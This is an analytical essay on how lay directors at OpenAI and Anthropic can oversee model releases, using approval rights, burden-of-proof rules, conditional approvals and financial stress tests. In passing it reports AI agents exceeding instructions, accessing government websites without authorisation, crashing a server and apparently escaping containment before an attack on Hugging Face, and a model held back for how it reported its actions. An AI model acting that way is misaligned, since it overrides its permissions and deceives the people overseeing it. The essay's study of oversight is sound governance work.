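- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not consider stockholders' financial interests.
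- The committee's chair can attend every meeting of the company's board and receives all the safety information its directors get.

The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists much the same commitments, including the power to halt a release that the thresholds would permit.

The power to delay a release suits lay directors because they don't have to win a technical argument to use it. A retired general who thinks that the testers were rushed can vote for a delay for that reason alone, without showing that the model has crossed a threshold. The chair's right to information is weaker than it looks, because if managers tell the company's directors little, the chair also learns little.

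The limits of the approval right are unclear. The coalition Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has not published the contract or explained what it counts as a safety and security matter. The right might cover training runs and military contracts, or little beyond product launches. OpenAI must notify California before materially changing the committee's authority. California's officials can meet senior managers every quarter, but they meet non-profit directors only twice a year, and those directors sit on a different committee.

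At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide on releases, with one exception. Sharma notes that the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both explicitly approve any risk report that relies heavily on the argument that the company adds relatively little to the risk from other developers.

The exception gives laypeople a question they can answer. Specialists have to estimate how much risk other developers' models pose, but whether that risk excuses adding a little more is a moral and political judgement. However, somebody must first decide whether a report relies "heavily" on the argument, and if managers decide, they can avoid the vote by giving the argument less space. Sharma asks who makes sure that the company obtains the required approvals. The safety and risk committee could do this by checking every report for the argument.

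| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides first | The chief executive or a delegate, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| When directors must approve | On safety and security matters, though the scope is unpublished | When a risk report relies heavily on the risk from other developers |
| Whether directors can stop a release that follows the company's rules | Yes, the committee can | Not stated for the committee; the full board could instruct or replace the chief executive |
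| What directors may weigh | Only the mission | Stockholders' interests, the people affected and the company's public purpose |

Delaware law puts Anthropic's board in charge of the company's managers, and the trust can appoint four of the board's seven members. But a director who wanted to stop a release would have to win a majority in a meeting that includes the chief executive who approved it. By contrast, OpenAI's chief executive does not sit on that company's committee.

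### One release through each process

GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at Critical, the highest danger level in its framework. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 10 August that internal tests had found large advances in hacking ability, and that OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level. At the level below, High, the framework forbids the company to release a model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At Critical, the company needs such safeguards while it is still developing the model, long before any release decision.

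OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that Astra was at the Critical level. With the right tools and access, it could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more reliably, added monitoring that could stop unauthorised activity, and limited access to its strongest hacking functions. OpenAI accepted that the limits would also block some legitimate work to repair security flaws. It released Astra on 3 September, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

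Under the formal process, the Safety Advisory Group would have recommended those safeguards, company leaders would have accepted them, and the committee could have demanded more or refused. The committee had little time to do either, because the release came 24 days after Help Net Security's report and two days after OpenAI confirmed the level. A director who worked three hours a week, as OpenAI's outside directors did in 2022, would have had about ten hours in those 24 days.

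The decision on Anthropic's Fable 5 would have followed a different process. The Frontier Red Team analysed how the model could help hackers. Under the policy that Sharma describes, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would then have judged whether the assessment and the added safeguards were adequate. The directors and trustees would have had a vote only if the case for release relied heavily on the claim that hackers could already get similar help from other companies' models. Otherwise the board's committee could have questioned the managers, but a lay member with doubts could not have voted against the release.

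### What the directors did and what the managers did

When the attorneys general announced the agreements, outsiders disagreed about how effective they would be. Robert Bartlett of Stanford Law School told KPBS (2025) that the committee was meant to have a "pretty active role" under the deal. A critic named Weissman, quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), called the non-profit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that the non-profit had ever imposed its values on the business. In *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025), Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, said it could request delays until the company had put certain protections in place. The committee's proceedings were confidential, so he would not say whether it had ever done so, and outsiders could not check.

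Kolter testified in *Musk v. Altman* on 12 May 2026 that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models", according to the transcript quoted in Not For Private Gain. Many other times, the committee's requests for information or more data before its final review had also delayed a model. He said that nobody had pushed back.

The testimony is the best public evidence that a safety committee at an AI developer has used its power, and it partly answers Weissman. But Kolter was describing his own committee, and the passages the coalition quotes leave out which models were delayed and for how long. The lack of pushback could mean that managers respect the committee, or that it has asked only for delays they could easily accept. KTVU's *Live updates* reports that the court dismissed Musk's claims. That ruling did not require the court to decide whether the delays had made any model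 safer.

The informal delays may be the more useful part of his account for lay directors. A committee can hold up a release without a vote or a confrontation by asking a question that managers cannot yet answer. But this involves no formal decision, so nobody can later tell whether the committee prevented something or was just slow.

Several larger pauses followed in 2026. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused some training of its most advanced models, including work on Astra and its successors, while it strengthened isolation and monitoring. In August, OpenAI wrote that a significant number of Astra workloads would stay paused until it had moved them to more secure systems. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August.

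In September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without authorisation. *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company then paused training of its most advanced models and said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards".

On 28 September OpenAI announced that it was holding back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for how it reported its actions to users. The model was also less likely than earlier ones to give up when a task became difficult, and Jain described a trade-off between this persistence and meeting the bar.

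| Event | Who acted, on the public evidence | The committee's part |
|---|---|---|
| Two formal delays and many informal ones, before May 2026 | The committee asked, and managers complied | Described under oath by its chair |
| Pauses in training, August 2026 | The company | Not established, though it was overseeing the review of the Hugging Face incident |
| Pause in training, September 2026 | The company | Not established |
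| GPT-6.1 Astra held back, September 2026 | The company, with reasons from its head of safety systems | Not established |

These events show that OpenAI's managers will sometimes hold back their own work, but the events are weak evidence about the directors. The committee may have privately pressed for all of the pauses, or it may have heard about them after managers had decided. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the committee had any part in the decisions that led to the Hugging Face attack, or whether anyone had told it about the earlier failures.

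Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra was also easier than holding back a company's only new product would be, because OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks earlier.

Managers who order a pause can end it whenever they choose. OpenAI promised to resume training when "we" are confident, which leaves open who must be confident and on what evidence. A committee with an approval right could name the missing safeguards and the person who will check them, then require its own consent before training resumes.

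### Five rules for deciding

The agreements confirm the committee's power but give no criteria for using it. If the members adopt rules before a hard case arises, they can check whether managers followed them without having to repeat the technical work themselves. Each of the following rules has a drawback.

**Thresholds should be set before testing.** A director can then compare the test result with a number that wasn't chosen to fit it. But a threshold covers only dangers that somebody thought of, and managers may treat any score just below it as proof of safety. It also fails if the framework doesn't specify what happens when a model reaches it. OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025 and was due for an update before any model reached the Critical level. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain complained that OpenAI had declared Astra Critical without making that update, and was improvising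 safeguards that the framework should already have contained. Those safeguards may have been good, but directors had no earlier standard to measure them against. Directors can ask managers to write down such safeguards before training a model that may reach the Critical level. Whether OpenAI's committee could insist on this depends on whether its approval right covers training.

**Those who want to release a model should bear the burden of proof.** This rule settles what happens when the evidence is unclear, which is when lay directors most need help. Its drawback is that it produces false alarms. Suppose a framework sets the threshold at a 20 per cent success rate in breaking into a computer network. One model's true rate is 25 per cent and another's is 10 per cent, but nobody knows these rates, and the testers can only estimate them by counting successes.

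| Rule for approving a release | Chance that it lets the 25% model through | Chance that it holds back the 10% model |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 10 successes in 50 attempts | 16% | 2% |
| No more than 4 successes in 50 attempts | 0.2% | 57% |
| No more than 28 successes in 200 attempts | under 0.1% | 3% |

The first rule approves a release unless the score reaches the threshold, so those who want a delay bear the burden of proof. The second requires managers to show that the true rate is very probably below 20 per cent. Five successes in 50 attempts would not show this, because a rate of 20 per cent would still be plausible. The second rule stops nearly every dangerous model, but also more than half of the models with a true rate of 10 per cent. The third rule requires equally strong evidence but uses four times as many attempts, and it stops almost none of the 10 per cent models. Placing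 the burden of proof on managers therefore gives them a reason to test more.

More testing is not always possible. A trial with volunteers may take months, and testers cannot measure a danger they have not imagined. A committee that demands certainty will never approve anything, so the committee has to state how much doubt it will accept. Frequent false alarms also do harm, because managers and directors stop taking alarms seriously.

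A committee can **approve a release with conditions and an end date**. For example, it might let the company offer a model to 200 selected customers until 1 March, on condition that by then an outside tester has tried for 40 hours to get past two named filters and failed. The approval should lapse on 1 March unless the committee renews it, so that managers have to bring the evidence on time. With an ordinary review date, the model would stay on sale if managers postponed the review.

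The committee's conditions have to address the danger as well as its latest symptom. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's agents crashed an internal server on 4 July 2026. The company repaired the server and restarted its hacking evaluations on 7 July, and the attack on Hugging Face followed. A lay director could have proposed a better condition, that the evaluations restart only after somebody had shown that the agents could no longer get out.

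Conditional approval works badly for a model whose files the company publishes, because nobody can recall the copies. For other models, conditions become harder to enforce as customers come to depend on the model, and the committee may start renewing approval out of habit. Nine releases a year with four conditions each would also give part-time directors 36 conditions to track, and they would soon stop checking them properly. It is better to have two conditions that a member has personally checked than ten that a manager has marked as complete.

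Each committee member, including any who dissent, should record in a few sentences which evidence persuaded them, what still worries them and what would change their mind. A lay director who cannot do this has probably relied more on someone's manner than on the evidence. The next committee can also use a written dissent to see what a member feared and check whether it happened.

Written records of members' reasons may be used in a lawsuit, so company lawyers will want to edit them. The secretary can write down each member's reasons during the meeting, in the member's own words. Even so, some directors will leave out doubts they would have raised in conversation.

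**Every override should be recorded.** Sharma proposes recording who decided to override a pause, and why, before the release, so that a chief executive cannot go ahead first and explain later. He adds that the board should decide in advance what happens when managers bypass a safeguard. They should have to report it promptly to the committee with a plan to correct it, and anyone responsible for an unauthorised override should face clear consequences.

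The memorandum with California does not give OpenAI's managers a right to override the committee. A rule that every override needs an authorised person's approval and a recorded reason would therefore matter more there for smaller decisions, such as skipping a planned test. The rule can cause harm in an emergency, for example if engineers need to replace a faulty model overnight and the authorised person is on a plane. To prevent this, the committee could let a named deputy authorise an exception that expires after 72 hours. Managers may also come to treat the recorded reason as a formality, for example by writing "business need" a dozen times in a year. Directors are more likely to notice this if they read the year's overrides together instead of one at a time.

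### Whether the company can afford to stop

A committee may have full legal power to stop a release and still be unable to use it, because the company has already spent the money that the model was supposed to earn. Sharma suggests that, before the board approves a launch, the chief financial officer should model a 90-day delay and report which computing bills would continue, what the company has promised customers, and what would happen to its cash, financial forecasts and employees' pay. He chose 90 days as a stress test, not as the right length for every delay.

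In this invented example, a developer earns $1 billion a month from its existing models and expects a new one to add $600 million a month. It has signed contracts for $1.1 billion of computing a month, including $300 million for running the new model, and its other costs are $300 million a month. It has $1.5 billion in cash, and its lenders can demand repayment if cash falls below $1 billion. It has promised some customers a total of $150 million if the model is late.

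| Over 90 days, in $ million | Launch on time | Delay | Delay, with preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue from existing models | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Revenue from the new model | 1,800 | 0 | 0 |
| Computing bills | −3,300 | −3,300 | −2,700 |
| Other costs | −900 | −900 | −900 |
| Payments to customers for lateness | 0 | −150 | 0 |
| Change in cash | +600 | −1,350 | −600 |
| Cash at the end | 2,100 | 150 | 900 |

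If the launch is late, the company loses $400 million a month, even before it pays its customers, and its cash would fall below the lenders' minimum after about 38 days. In practice, the committee could stop the release only for those 38 days, whatever powers its legal documents gave it. A longer delay could ruin the company, and any director who insisted on one would be told so.

The last column shows the same delay at a company that prepared for one. Its computing contracts let it resell $200 million of unused capacity a month, and its sales contracts set no fixed date. It still ends $100 million short of the lenders' minimum, so it would need to raise at least that much more before setting a launch date. These arrangements are easy to make early but almost impossible once the delay has begun, so the test should come before the launch date is public. Directors with a background in finance,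 such as Chris Liddell at Anthropic, are well suited to ask for it.

False alarms can also be expensive in this example. A delay leaves the unprepared company with $1.95 billion less than an on-time launch would. Under the strict rule with 50 attempts, a model below the threshold has a 57 per cent chance of a false alarm. If every false alarm caused the full delay, the expected cost would be about $1.1 billion. With 200 attempts it would be less than $60 million, so the extra 150 attempts would almost certainly cost less than they save.

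The test depends on forecasts from an officer who reports to the chief executive. An optimistic forecast of the new model's revenue exaggerates the loss from a delay, so the committee should compare the forecasts for earlier launches with what those models earned. The table may also overstate the loss if customers buy three months later, or understate it if they leave permanently for a competitor. The table also leaves out managers' pay. If their bonuses depend on the quarter's revenue, everyone the directors ask about the model's safety will lose money by recommending a delay. The board can remove that problem by not tying bonuses to a launch date for anyone who contributes to the safety case.

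OpenAI's directors face a further difficulty because they are not allowed to consider stockholders' financial interests on safety matters. The commercial company's audit committee could run the test months before a release and tell the safety committee only whether the company could survive a delay. Financial concerns may still influence the decision, because managers can argue that a bankrupt OpenAI could not pursue its mission, so the mission requires a launch. That argument is much weaker if the company has funded the pause in advance.

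### Whether to publish the decision

In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (2026), Yoshino and Lemos argue that AI developers need something like Meta's Oversight Board, of which both are members. Meta launched the Board in 2019, after several crises, to review its decisions about posts on its social networks. The Board has issued more than 200 decisions, and Meta has had to obey its rulings on whether a particular post stays up. The Board has also made more than 300 non-binding recommendations and, by its own count, Meta has adopted about 75 per cent of them in whole or in part.

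Yoshino and Lemos ask for an independent body whose funding the company cannot withdraw. Its members would serve fixed terms, and the company could remove them only for cause. The body would judge specific decisions against standards that the company cannot change for convenience, and publish its reasons. The company would have to respond publicly, even to advice it was free to reject. They argue that published decisions create precedents, let outsiders criticise the reasoning and help to show that the company has not captured its overseers. They fault Anthropic's trust for "near-total opacity" and for giving trustees terms of only one year. They also complained in July that the trust's agreement was not public, but Anthropic filed it with its prospectus in October.

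Both writers have an interest in the approach they recommend, and they admit that the Board is far from perfect. The comparison with AI is also loose. Anyone can read a disputed post and judge whether the Board was right to restore it, and Meta can quickly restore or remove it. Few outsiders have seen the evidence behind a decision to release a model, and the effects of a release may be impossible to reverse. Published reasons would still help the lay directors themselves, because a new member could read how the committee had treated earlier models and ask why it was now applying a lower standard.

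Some safety evidence cannot be published. A full explanation of why a committee stopped a release might reveal which steps in making a weapon the model can help with, or how testers got past its filters. Even an attacker who learns only that one filter is weak knows where to start. Managers can also have less serious reasons for secrecy, such as protecting trade secrets or avoiding embarrassment, and can present these as safety concerns. A lay director may struggle to tell these from real safety concerns.

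Most of what outsiders need to know about a committee's decision is less sensitive than the evidence behind it. In November 2025 Kolter would not say whether his committee had ever delayed a model. In May 2026 he gave the number of formal requests in open court, and it is hard to see how an attacker could have used it. Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to disclose when and how the committee has used its authority, and suggests using the annual public report that the memorandum requires. A committee could publish the decision, the vote, the general reason and any conditions immediately, and describe a weak safeguard only after engineers have repaired it. It could send its full reasons to an outside evaluator, who would publicly confirm that the short version was fair.
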